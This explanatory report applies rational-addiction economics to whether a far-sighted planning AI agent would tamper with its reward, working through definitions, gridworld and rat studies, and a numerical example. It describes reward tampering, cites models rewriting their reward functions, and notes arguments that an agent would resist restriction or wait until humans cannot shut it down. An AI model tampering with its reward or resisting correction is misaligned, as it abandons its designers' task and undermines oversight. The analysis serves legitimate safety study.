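# Would a far-sighted planning agent tamper with its own reward? What the economics of addiction says

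## The question and the terms it needs

Reward tampering is behaviour in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. For example, a robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor could tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens rather than clean. The question is whether a planning agent that predicts the consequences of tampering, including those for itself, would still do it. Economists have argued for decades about a similar choice, in which a person who knows what a drug does takes the first dose anyway. We can use their models and data to work through the machine's choice step by step.

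Evidence of tampering in real systems is thin. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes language models that rewrote their own reward functions after researchers trained them on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. They did so in under 1% of trials, and the training was artificial.

A common answer is that a clever enough agent would foresee the harm and leave its reward alone. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the literature on wireheading (an older name for reward tampering) and found that this was the accepted belief about agents that can predict the results of modifying themselves. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The usual illustration,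 which Yampolskiy takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not currently want anyone killed.

Other researchers assume an equally far-sighted agent and reach the opposite conclusion. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents a software demonstration of idealised learning agents. In one of its worlds, a small grid, an agent that steps on a special tile can replace all its later rewards with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. The paper calls this "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do for an agent that wishes to maximise reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same argument about far more capable systems, and adds that such an agent would have reason to wait until humans could no longer shut it down.

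The disagreement is mostly about what counts as harm. Gandhi judges the pill by the values he holds before taking it, while the agent on the grid judges the tile by the reward it will receive afterwards, and by that measure the tile does no harm. Even if both forecast the outcome perfectly, they still need a standard for valuing it. And even when tampering harms the agent by its own measure, the harm may come late, and an impatient agent can foresee it and accept it.

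An agent's forecasts can also be wrong, so foresight is a matter of degree. Yampolskiy illustrates this with an agent that predicts the effects of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy. He argues that one such decision in a hundred would go wrong, so a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go astray almost at once. The arithmetic is loose because it applies the error rate for self-modification to decisions of every sort and treats every mistaken forecast as dangerous.

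### Planning, utility and habit

A planning agent, or planner, predicts the results of its courses of action and picks the one whose results it values most. Utility is a number that measures how much it values a result. For a standard reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, utility is the total reward it receives. Other planners attach utility to states of the world. Omohundro's example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. If the machine represents "winning" correctly, raising the counter that records its wins adds nothing to its utility.

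Most planners also care about when utility arrives. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. If u₀ is utility now, u₁ utility next period and so on, the planner maximises

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. With γ at 0.9, a utility of 10 two periods ahead counts as 8.1 today, and with γ at 0.3 it counts as 0.9.

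Addiction adds a link between periods, because what a person consumed last year affects what the same dose does today. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) treats addiction as a consistent plan and represents this link with a stock variable. *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), a summary of a later paper, gives the utility function as u(c, S, y), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and S is the stock of "addictive capital". S is the habit stock, the accumulated effect of past consumption on present utility. The same cigarette gives different utility to a new smoker and to someone who has smoked for ten years. For an agent that tampers, S would stand for the accumulated effect of past tampering. Habituation, or tolerance, is the fall in satisfaction from the same dose as S grows.

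### What counts as tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering in terms of the reward process. This process includes a reward function (usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number), a mechanism that gathers the information, and often a way for a user to correct the function. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designer has in mind. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the reward process itself, so that the observed reward no longer reflects how well the agent does the task.

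An agent can tamper with its reward by changing the reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' running example, a gridworld, the agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, but the user wants only diamonds. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock, each at either +1 or −1. The parameters initially favour rocks, which is wrong. The user corrects them if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip them by stepping on special tiles. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering.

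An agent can instead falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. In their gridworld version, the agent sticks fake diamonds onto its own camera lens, and the reward function counts them whenever the agent looks at the goal area. If the agent uses the same camera to navigate, it has some reason not to do this, because it would lose information it needs to collect more reward. That reason no longer applies if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors.

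Exploiting a badly specified reward is different from tampering with it. If a reward function gives high reward to situations its designers never intended to reward, an agent can seek out those situations without altering the function or its sensors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, which includes both this case and exploiting bugs in the learning environment. Everitt and colleagues don't count such gaming as reward tampering, although they do count falsified inputs as a special variety of it. Some cases are borderline. Certain versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of ordinary moves, so an agent could in principle rewrite its score without leaving the game.

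Tampering resembles a first dose of an addictive drug because, unlike gaming a reward function that stays the same, it may change the reward that the agent's later actions yield, or even what the agent later aims at.

"Wireheading" has no such settled definition. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists it separately from reward tampering and defines it as an agent modifying its own reward processing. Yampolskiy stretches the word to include counterfeit money and cheating in exams. "Reward tampering" is the more useful term, as Everitt and colleagues use it to cover tampering with both the reward function and its inputs.

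### Where the comparison with addiction comes from

The older word traces back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that electrically stimulating certain parts of the brain acts as a reward. The finding was partly luck. According to *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), an electrode missed its target in the midbrain, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock. Olds later withheld food from this rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat learned to go down the right arm, where it received stimulation at the halfway point. It stopped there every time and never reached the food.

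In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus often pressed a pedal for stimulation about 5,000 times an hour, and would do so for months if the experimenters kept testing them. Well-fed rats crossing an electrified grid endured far more painful foot shocks to reach more stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat.

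In the popular version of the story, which Yampolskiy repeats, the animals lose all interest in food and die early. A later experiment supports only part of this. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight. But because the stimulation was continuous, no rat had to give up a meal to get it. The result shows that the current itself does little lasting damage, but it does not contradict earlier reports of rats that chose the lever over food.

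The rats are quite a good analogy for one class of machine, reinforcement learners. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers a reinforcement learner with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it control its own observations. The learner's action raises its observed reward just as the rat's lever press did, and Hibbard calls the analogy precise. He adds that no such precise analogy exists for agents without a reward signal. The rats are also poor evidence about planning. Olds found that on the first run of a new day they ran straight through a maze to the pedal before receiving any current that day, so they did anticipate the reward. But anticipating a reward takes much less planning than weighing it against starvation a week later.

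People who take drugs are a closer match, since many of them know the risks. Yampolskiy calls drug use a classic example of human wireheading, and *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) uses a model of substance addiction in animals and people to analyse wireheading in artificial learners. In his chapter *A Rationally Addicted Artificial Superintelligence* (2018), the economist James D. Miller applies the economic theory of rational addiction to how a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, might act.

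Yampolskiy writes that direct brain stimulation, unlike drug use, does not produce growing tolerance, a difference that bears heavily on the planner's choice. Olds's data support this for some electrode sites but not others. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then returned to the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, responded 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the full 24. The second rat became satiated within a day, but did not show the lasting tolerance of a habitual drug user. An agent that tampers with its reward might resemble either the drug user or the rat with the hypothalamic electrode, and the definition of reward tampering does not determine which.

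### A running example

A small example, with numbers invented for this report, illustrates the choice. In each period an agent either works or tampers. It starts fresh, tampering leaves it habituated in the next period, and one period of work makes it fresh again. The habit stock therefore takes only two values, whereas a real one would build up and fade gradually.

| State this period | If it works | If it tampers |
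|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10, and stays fresh | 14, and becomes habituated |
| Habituated | 2, and becomes fresh | 7, and stays habituated |

Habituation makes the agent worse off whatever it does. The payoff from tampering drops from 14 to 7, and the payoff from work drops from 10 to 2. Because work loses more value than tampering, the gain from tampering over working rises from 14 − 10 = 4 when the agent is fresh to 7 − 2 = 5 when it is habituated. Like a heavy smoker, an agent can thus get less out of tampering than it once did and still have a stronger immediate reason to do it.

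The example also shows that a planner with perfect foresight may either work or tamper, depending on γ. Suppose a fresh agent compares steady work with tampering once and then working. Both courses leave it fresh after two periods, so only those two periods affect the comparison. Steady work is worth 10 + 10γ, and tampering once and then working is worth 14 + 2γ. When γ is 0.9, the totals are 19 and 15.8, so the agent works. When γ is 0.3, they are 13 and 14.6, so it tampers.

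Every part of this set-up is open to challenge. In the table, habituation is the only drawback of tampering. Without it, tampering would yield 14 in every period, and an agent that counts reward would tamper at any discount factor. The figures also apply only if the agent values a tampered future by the satisfaction it will then receive. An agent that judges by its current reward function might give the 14 no credit. Discounting determines how much weight the later 2 or 7 gets, and some forms of it produce an agent whose later selves abandon the plan. Such an agent might do better by commitment, which means restricting in advance what it can do later. Learned habit may also bypass the calculation, because an agent that has often received reward for tampering may do it again at the next opportunity, whatever it would have chosen by planning.

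## How a consistent planner decides: the rational addiction model

Becker and Murphy claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational. They had in mind an agent that always keeps to its plans, forecasts its own future correctly, and has no learned habits that interfere with its calculations. Economists call this agent time-consistent, meaning that its later selves will want to carry out what it plans now. If such an agent would tamper with its reward, then foresight alone does not prevent tampering.

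The claim sounds odd because drugs seem to change what people want. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, had already proposed treating tastes as fixed and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and "consumption capital", the lasting effect of past consumption. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say this is because the listener has become better at listening, so that each hour yields more of the same enjoyment, whereas most people would say his taste has changed. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce the euphoria he wants. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it becomes harder to produce, he will take more and more heroin and get less and less out of it.

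Stigler and Becker point out that some people may avoid heroin only because they anticipate the harm. This corresponds to the belief that a far-sighted agent will leave its reward alone. But they add that a person who accurately anticipates the harm and takes heroin anyway is better off, by his own measure, than if someone had prevented him. So a person with foresight may abstain or become addicted, and we need a model to work out which to expect.

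### The full price of a dose

In Becker and Murphy's model, utility at each moment, u(y, c, S), depends partly on the habit stock S, which changes according to

growth of S = c − d·S

where c is consumption of the addictive good and d is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If d is 0.2 a year, a stock of 10 fades at a rate of 2 a year, and someone who consumes 2 a year keeps it level. (The full equation has another term for deliberate efforts to reduce the stock.) The person chooses the plan with the highest total utility, in which utility t years ahead has the weight e^(−σt). The rate of time preference, σ, measures impatience. If a period lasts one year, the discount factor γ is e^(−σ), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a σ of about 0.11, and a γ of 0.6 to about 0.51.

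The full price of a dose is its market price plus the discounted value of the harm it will do later, both to utility and to earnings. Suppose each unit of stock does a constant harm k per year, and a dose adds one unit, which fades at rate d. If the person discounts future harm at rate σ, the discounted total is k/(σ + d). With k at 1 and d at 0.1, the total is 5 for a fairly patient person with σ at 0.1, but only 1 for someone with σ at 0.9. People in this model "recognize the addictive nature of choices that they make" (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001). They consume anyway when the gain exceeds the full price.

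As σ grows without limit, the present value of future harm shrinks to zero, and ignoring that harm becomes "rational" in the model's sense. Becker and Murphy concede that this is a weak concept of rationality. Stigler and Becker had taken a stricter view in a footnote, where they held that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply no discounting. Becker and Murphy reply that a short remaining life has much the same effect as impatience. For someone who does not discount the future, one divided by the remaining years of life is roughly equivalent to σ, so a person with ten years left acts somewhat like a younger person with a σ of 0.1.

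To apply this to reward tampering, let c stand for tampering and S for habituation, and replace lost earnings with lost ability at the task. The reward from work that the agent gives up takes the place of the market price. In the running example, this is 10 for a fresh agent and only 2 for a habituated one. The analogy with cigarettes is imperfect here, because a heavy smoker pays the same for a packet as a beginner does. Lost ability makes quitting harder, which is a reason not to start. But once the agent has started, lost ability also means that it gives up less reward by tampering again.

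### When one dose leads to the next

Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more of it later. This happens when the good has the property of adjacent complementarity. Let F(c, S) be the person's payoff at a given moment, after he has chosen the best amount of everything else and allowed for lost earnings. The condition is

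(σ + 2d)·F_cs > −F_ss

The term F_cs is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of an extra dose, so it measures something like craving. The term −F_ss measures how quickly the harm worsens as the stock grows, so it is large if the tenth unit of stock does much more harm than the first.

Becker and Murphy's condition follows from how an extra unit of stock affects today's decision. The extra unit raises the value of a dose by F_cs, but it also raises the harm the dose will do, because the dose's residue now adds to a larger stock. This extra harm starts at −F_ss per unit of time. It fades at rate 2d, because the old stock and the new residue each decay at rate d, and the person discounts it at rate σ, so its present value is −F_ss/(σ + 2d). The extra stock makes the person consume more if F_cs is larger than this.

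Suppose that F_cs is 1, −F_ss is 0.5 and d is 0.1. If σ is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.3 and the good isn't addictive. If σ is 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.6 and the good is addictive. So the same drug, with the same effects on the body, can be addictive to an impatient person and not to a patient one. Faster decay has a similar effect. If σ is 0.1 but d is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.7 and the good is again addictive. Harm that wears off quickly is less of a deterrent, and the same goes for an agent's habituation if it fades quickly.

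A good can produce tolerance without being addictive. The agent in the running example becomes more inclined to tamper only because its gain from tampering over working rises from 4 to 5. If tampering gave the habituated agent 5 instead of 7, its tolerance would be greater. But working would still give it 2, so the gain would be 5 − 2 = 3, and tampering once would make it less inclined to tamper again.

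In the example, habituation depends only on the agent's action in the previous period. Becker and Murphy note that in this special case, which the economist Marcel Boyer had studied, adjacent complementarity depends only on the sign of F_cs. Here F_cs is positive (5 − 4 = 1), so tampering is potentially addictive for the agent at any discount factor. Whether the agent ever starts tampering depends on the size of the payoffs and on its patience.

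### Solving the running example

The agent has to weigh a gain now against a loss later. A fresh agent that keeps working gets 10 in every period, and a habituated agent that keeps tampering gets 7. Being habituated therefore costs 3 in every period from the next one onwards, and the present value of that loss is

3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + … = 3γ/(1 − γ)

The immediate gain from tampering is 4 for a fresh agent and 5 for a habituated one. A fresh agent starts tampering if 4 > 3γ/(1 − γ), or γ < 4/7 (about 0.571). A habituated agent continues tampering if 5 > 3γ/(1 − γ), or γ < 0.625. Alternating between work and tampering never does better than the choices below.

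| Discount factor | Fresh agent | Habituated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.571 | Starts tampering and never stops | Continues |
| Between 0.571 and 0.625 | Works | Continues |
| Above 0.625 | Works | Quits |

In the middle range, the agent would never start tampering but would not stop if it had already started. When γ = 0.6, for example, a fresh agent that always works gets 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25, and a habituated agent that always tampers gets 7/(1 − 0.6) = 17.5. If the habituated agent quits, it gets 2 now and is fresh from the next period, which is worth 2 + 0.6 × 25 = 17, so it keeps tampering. If a fresh agent tampers, it gets 14 now and is habituated afterwards, which is worth 14 + 0.6 × 17.5 = 24.5. This is less than the 25 it gets from working, so it works.

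We can express the same result using the full price of tampering, which is the reward from work the agent gives up now plus the future harm. That harm is 0.6 × (25 − 17.5) = 4.5 in either state. A fresh agent gives up 10 from work, so the full price is 14.5 and it doesn't tamper, because tampering is worth 14 to it. A habituated agent gives up only 2, so the full price is 6.5 and it tampers, because tampering is worth 7.

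Starting to tamper can also be worthwhile only because the agent plans to continue. If the agent had to quit after tampering once, it would tamper only if γ were below 0.5. With γ at 0.55, tampering once and then quitting is worth about 21.8, steady work 22.2, and steady tampering 22.6, so the agent prefers steady work to tampering once but prefers steady tampering to both.

These margins are narrow. At γ = 0.6, a fresh agent that tampered by mistake would lose 2% by its own measure (0.5 out of 25), but its designers would lose all its future work. Skog (2005) makes a similar point about people in *Choice, Social Interaction and Addiction*. He argues that they look ahead, though not with full rationality, and that lapses in rationality that hardly matter with ordinary goods can have dramatic effects with addictive ones.

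Even a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) tampers if it knows how many periods it has left, but it waits until the last one. In that period tampering yields 14 and working yields 10, and there are no later rewards to reduce. With two periods left, the agent works first and then tampers, because that yields 10 + 14 = 24, while tampering first yields 14 + 7 = 21. This is an extreme form of Becker and Murphy's point about old age.

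The deterrent would also disappear if the agent could easily undo its habituation. Stigler and Becker remark that a heroin user would be even better off if a technology (they tentatively suggest methadone) reduced the addictive effects. Suppose the agent can become fresh again at the start of any period by giving up some payoff. If each reset takes away less than 4, the agent can tamper and reset every period for a net payoff above 10, which beats steady work at any discount factor. People have few ways to reverse habituation, but software might be able to do it easily by restoring an earlier copy of part of itself.

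### Why history matters

The middle range of the table is a small version of what Becker and Murphy call an unstable steady state. In a steady state, consumption exactly replaces the stock that decays, so c = d·S. If the state is stable, a person who drifts away from it returns. Near an unstable one, an extra unit of stock raises consumption by more than the d needed to replace what that unit loses, so stock and consumption both grow. Just below the unstable point, both fall until the person abstains.

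Stronger adjacent complementarity makes an unstable steady state more likely. Becker and Murphy argue that many addictive goods have an unstable steady state with a high, stable one above it, so consumers end up either near zero or as heavy users. They cite cigarettes and cocaine, which few people consume regularly in small amounts. Alcohol consumption is spread more evenly, which they attribute to many people not being addicted to it. *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) finds a similar split through a different mechanism. In its model, past consumption makes people more impatient, so short-sighted addicts and far-sighted abstainers can exist side by side.

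When the model has an unstable steady state, a temporary event can have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who takes up heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. The stress temporarily raises the drug's value to him, and by the time he returns home he has built up a habit stock high enough to keep him addicted. Without the war, he would have ended up abstaining.

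The same thing can happen to the agent with γ at 0.6. Suppose the task is harder than usual for one period, so that work pays a fresh agent 9 instead of 10. Work is then worth 9 + 0.6 × 25 = 24, and tampering is still worth 24.5, so the agent tampers. The task returns to normal in the next period, but the agent is now habituated and keeps tampering for good, as it foresaw when it started. A temporary event can also end the tampering. If tampering pays a habituated agent only 6 for one period, continuing is worth 16.5 and quitting 17, so it quits and doesn't start again. With γ at 0.5, a brief interruption would have no lasting effect, because a fresh agent with that discount factor immediately starts tampering again.

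The record of soldiers is a weak test of the theory. Becker and Murphy report that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after returning to the United States, although many did not and others switched to alcohol. Quitting and continuing both fit the model, since a veteran should quit if his stock was below the unstable level and continue if it was above. To predict who would quit, we would have to know each veteran's stock and his unstable level.

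### Abrupt quitting and binges

In Becker and Murphy's model, a rational person ends a strong addiction abruptly, even though quitting gradually might avoid the worst of withdrawal. When present and future consumption strongly reinforce each other, high consumption now makes sense only if high consumption will follow, and low consumption only if low consumption will follow, so a moderate dose fits neither plan. At a critical level of the stock, the best plan therefore jumps from heavy use to rapid decline, and if the jump is large enough, the person stops at once. He accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, which takes no special strength of will in this model.

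The running example can't test this argument because its agent has no option to tamper a little, but it does show the trade-off in quitting. A habituated agent that quits gives up 5 now to gain 3 in every later period. With γ at 0.9, those later gains have a present value of 27.

A consistent plan can include binges if the person has two stocks that change at different speeds. Becker and Murphy's example is overeating. Eating builds up an appetite for more eating, which grows and fades quickly, and it builds up weight, which changes slowly and makes further eating less attractive. The person eats more as their appetite grows, until they have gained enough weight that they start to diet. Their appetite then fades, and the cycle restarts once they have lost the weight. An agent could behave similarly if tampering were quickly habit-forming but slowly damaged something it needed in order to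 tamper. So if we saw an agent tamper, stop and start again, we could not conclude that it was failing to keep to a plan.

### Addicts who say they want to stop

In *More than Enough*, a review of a later book by Becker, Elster (1997) objected that this kind of theory doesn't fit many addicts' ambivalence or their wish for more self-control. Elster and Skog (1999), in the introduction to their collection *Getting Hooked*, describe addiction as, at the most basic level, weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgment. Skog (1999), in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction*, explains why this is awkward for Becker and Murphy's model. A rational person must at least act on his preferences, and people who say they would like to stop but carry on don't seem to do that.

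Becker and Murphy had anticipated the complaint. They compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both mean that they will change once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term losses. An addict may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time, because nobody knows in advance which method will suit him. Becker and Murphy also answer the objection that the addicts in their model are implausibly happy. They argue that people often take up drugs because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier without them.

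The reply accounts for some ambivalence. With γ at 0.6, the habituated agent's prospects are worth 17.5, and a fresh agent's are worth 25. The habituated agent would give up as much as 7.5 to be fresh again at once, but it won't quit, because quitting is worth only 17. So it can wish it weren't addicted and still choose not to stop. *Does the rational theory of addiction suffer explanatory impotence?* argues that the theory has trouble telling willing addicts from unwilling ones. The example captures part of this difference, because if we made both agents fresh, the one with γ at 0.5 would start again and the one with γ at 0.6 would not. But neither agent is acting against its own judgment.

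The reply doesn't explain why some people ask others to restrain them. Blocking the agent's access to tampering lowers the value of its prospects from 17.5 to 17, so the agent should resist the restriction and certainly not pay for it. This follows from Stigler and Becker's conclusion that preventing an informed user from taking heroin makes him worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Harmful Addiction* (2004) changes the model to account for such requests. It calls consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen if he could have committed himself in advance, and it calls a good addictive if consuming it leads to more compulsive consumption of it. In this model, a policy that only limits the available drugs makes the addict better off, while one that only raises the cost of taking them makes him worse off. Present bias could also explain the wish to be restrained.

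Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, objects more broadly that rational addiction theories are empirically unfalsifiable and that their advocates defend wildly inaccurate assumptions with ad hoc stories. The reply about marriage is open to this criticism, because one can always suppose that an addict who fails to quit hasn't yet found an easy enough method. The criticism is less convincing against the prediction that an expected future price rise will reduce consumption today, because economists have tested that prediction with data on cigarettes.

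Some of these objections carry less weight for a machine. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, doubts that real people act on the calculations in the mathematical appendixes of economics journals. He is probably right about smokers. But a program that searches over possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest discounted reward does make such calculations, at least approximately. So the model may describe an ideal planning agent better than it describes the people Becker and Murphy devised it for. This does not establish whether existing AI systems plan this way.

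### Not knowing whether one is prone

Becker and Murphy assume that the consumer knows exactly what the drug will do to him, which is a lot to assume, especially about someone who has never tried it. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) relaxes this assumption and keeps the rest of the framework. In it, the drug harms some people more than others, and each person has beliefs about how much it will harm him, which he updates correctly as he consumes. Everyone makes the best choice given the information he has, but some people still become addicted and regret it. Most often, these are people who are prone to addiction but believed it couldn't happen to them.

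To see how much difference this makes, suppose the agent in the running example doesn't know whether tampering will habituate it. With probability p it is prone to habituation, and the usual payoffs apply. Otherwise it is immune and gets 14 every time it tampers. It learns which is true after tampering once.

With γ at 0.6, tampering is worth 24.5 to a prone agent and 14/(1 − 0.6) = 35 to an immune one, while work is worth 25. The agent should therefore try tampering unless p is above about 0.95. If it turns out to be prone, it is now habituated and keeps tampering, which is worth 17.5 from then on. It will regret having started because it now knows that work would have been better, even though trying was a good choice given what it knew at the time.

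Patience hardly deters tampering when the agent doesn't know whether it is prone. With γ at 0.9, steady work is worth 100. A prone agent that tampers once and then quits gets 14 + 0.9 × 92 = 96.8, and an immune one that tampers for good gets 140. The agent risks losing 3.2 for a chance to gain 40, so it tries tampering unless p, the probability that it is prone, is above about 0.93. If it knew it was prone, it would not tamper at all. The case for trying tampering assumes the harm is reversible. If one attempt could cause permanent damage, a patient agent would have much more reason to be careful.

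*Compulsive and Addictive Consumption* (Bose and Makris, 2010) makes the uncertainty last longer. The consumer has random cravings, which past consumption may make more likely, and doesn't fully know the process that produces them. The consumer therefore relapses repeatedly, which looks irrational, and a policy that provides information about the true process can make the consumer better off. For an agent that might tamper with its reward, more information could either encourage or discourage tampering. With γ at 0.9, an agent that learns it is prone keeps working, while one that learns it is immune tampers permanently.

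## Foreseeing one's own habituation

An agent can know that tampering will habituate it and still misjudge by how much. It has to predict two changes, which Rabin (2011), in *Healthy Habits*, treats as separate properties of a harmful habit. The same dose will satisfy the agent less (14 falls to 7 in the running example), and going without will feel worse (10 falls to 2).

With γ at 0.9, an agent that predicts both changes correctly never starts tampering. A payoff received in every period from the next one onwards is worth nine times its amount, because 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Tampering forever is worth 14 + 9 × 7 = 77, against 100 for steady work. If an accident habituated this agent, it would quit, since quitting is worth 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 and continuing is worth 70. Correct foresight can also justify continuing, as it does for the agent with γ at 0.6.

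Rabin complains that rational addiction theory concentrated on continuing an addiction rather than starting one. Becker and Murphy looked for levels of consumption at which a person would choose to remain addicted, although everyone begins unaddicted. He compares this to studying suicide by asking only whether it is rational for the dead to stay dead. The complaint also applies to machines, since an agent begins without having tampered with its reward, and we most want to predict whether it will tamper the first time.

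In Strulik's *Smoking Kills* (2017), smokers know that smoking shortens their lives. Those who also foresee their own addiction put off heavy smoking until old age, when they have little time left to get hooked, much as the perfectly patient agent waits until its last period to tamper. But actual smoking in the United States peaks at around age 40 on average and then declines. Strulik gets closer to this pattern by assuming that people plan ahead and understand the damage to their health but overlook how smoking builds the habit.

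### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give a more general account of the mistake. In their view, people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. If a person's habit stock is S now and will be different later, the utility he predicts from consuming c later is

(1 − α)·u(c, future S) + α·u(c, present S)

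When α is 0, the prediction is correct, and when α is 1, he expects his tastes not to change at all. He is otherwise rational. He foresees how his habit stock will change and picks the plan with the highest predicted total.

Loewenstein and his co-authors cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that shows this pattern with hunger. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose and would be hungry when the snack came, 78% picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who were full both times. Among those who were hungry when they chose but would be full when the snack came, 42% picked an unhealthy one. They allowed for the change in their hunger, but not enough, even though everyone has plenty of experience of being hungry and then full.

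Suppose the fresh agent has an α of 0.4. It predicts that tampering will pay 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.8 once it is habituated, when the true figure is 7. For any α, it predicts 7 + 7α, so tampering forever looks worth

14 + 9 × (7 + 7α) = 77 + 63α

This exceeds the 100 from steady work if α is above 23/63, or about 0.365. At α = 0.4 it comes to 102.2, so the agent starts.

Once the agent is habituated, the same bias discourages it from quitting. It projects its dulled tastes onto life after quitting, and predicts a reward from work of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 when the actual reward will be 10. It therefore values quitting at 2 + 9 × 6.8 = 63.2, less than the 70 it gets from carrying on.

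| Choice, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.4 | Looks worth | Is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh: always work | 100 | 100 |
| Fresh: always tamper | 102.2 | 77 |
| Habituated: quit and work | 63.2 | 92 |
| Habituated: keep tampering | 70 | 70 |

The agent ends up with 23% less than it could have had, by its own measure. It never notices an opportunity to do better, because at each point it picks the option that looks best.

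More patience can deter tampering only if α is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With a discount factor of γ, the agent starts tampering if α is above 1 − 4/(7γ), a threshold that rises toward 3/7 as γ approaches 1. An agent with α above 3/7 expects tampering to yield more than 10 in every period, even after it habituates, so giving the future more weight makes tampering look better.

In this example the agent carries out its plan, which was to tamper forever. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe people who don't carry out their plans, such as a stressed undergraduate who takes up smoking, intending to quit after graduation, but is addicted by then and carries on. The agent can do the same if α is 0.35 and the task is harder than usual for one period, so that work yields a reward of 9. Steady work is then worth 99, while tampering once and then quitting looks worth 99.3 and tampering forever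 looks worth only 99.05. The agent tampers, intending to stop. In the next period quitting looks worth 66.8 and continuing looks worth 70, so it continues. It changes course because its forecast has changed. It still weighs present and future exactly as it did before, though an outside observer might put the change down to weak will.

### Do people foresee their habits?

Young smokers seem to badly underestimate how likely they are to keep smoking. In American survey data that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 15% of high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day thought they might be smoking in five years. Five years later, 42% were smoking, and 28% were smoking daily. Of the students who already smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to be smoking, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. It makes sense that the lighter smokers made the larger error, since they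 had more habituation ahead of them. But overconfidence about willpower would also make forecasts too low, as Loewenstein and colleagues concede, so the survey can't isolate projection bias.

A small experiment comes closer. Badger and colleagues (2007) studied 13 abstinent heroin addicts for eight weeks while they were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how the participants made real choices between sums of cash and an extra dose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before receiving their current dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just after. The median value of the future dose was $60 when they were craving and $35 when they were sated. Since the dose and the day were the same, participants who forecast correctly would have valued it equally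 both times. While craving, they valued an extra dose taken immediately at $75.

*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* gives some reason to doubt that craving simply made the participants careless with money. In that study, patients with opioid use disorder would pay more for drug-related items when their craving was high, but not for other things they liked equally well. Still, 13 participants is a very small sample, and the result concerns cravings that come and go within days, which these participants had experienced many times. The first-time user has to forecast a slower and less familiar change.

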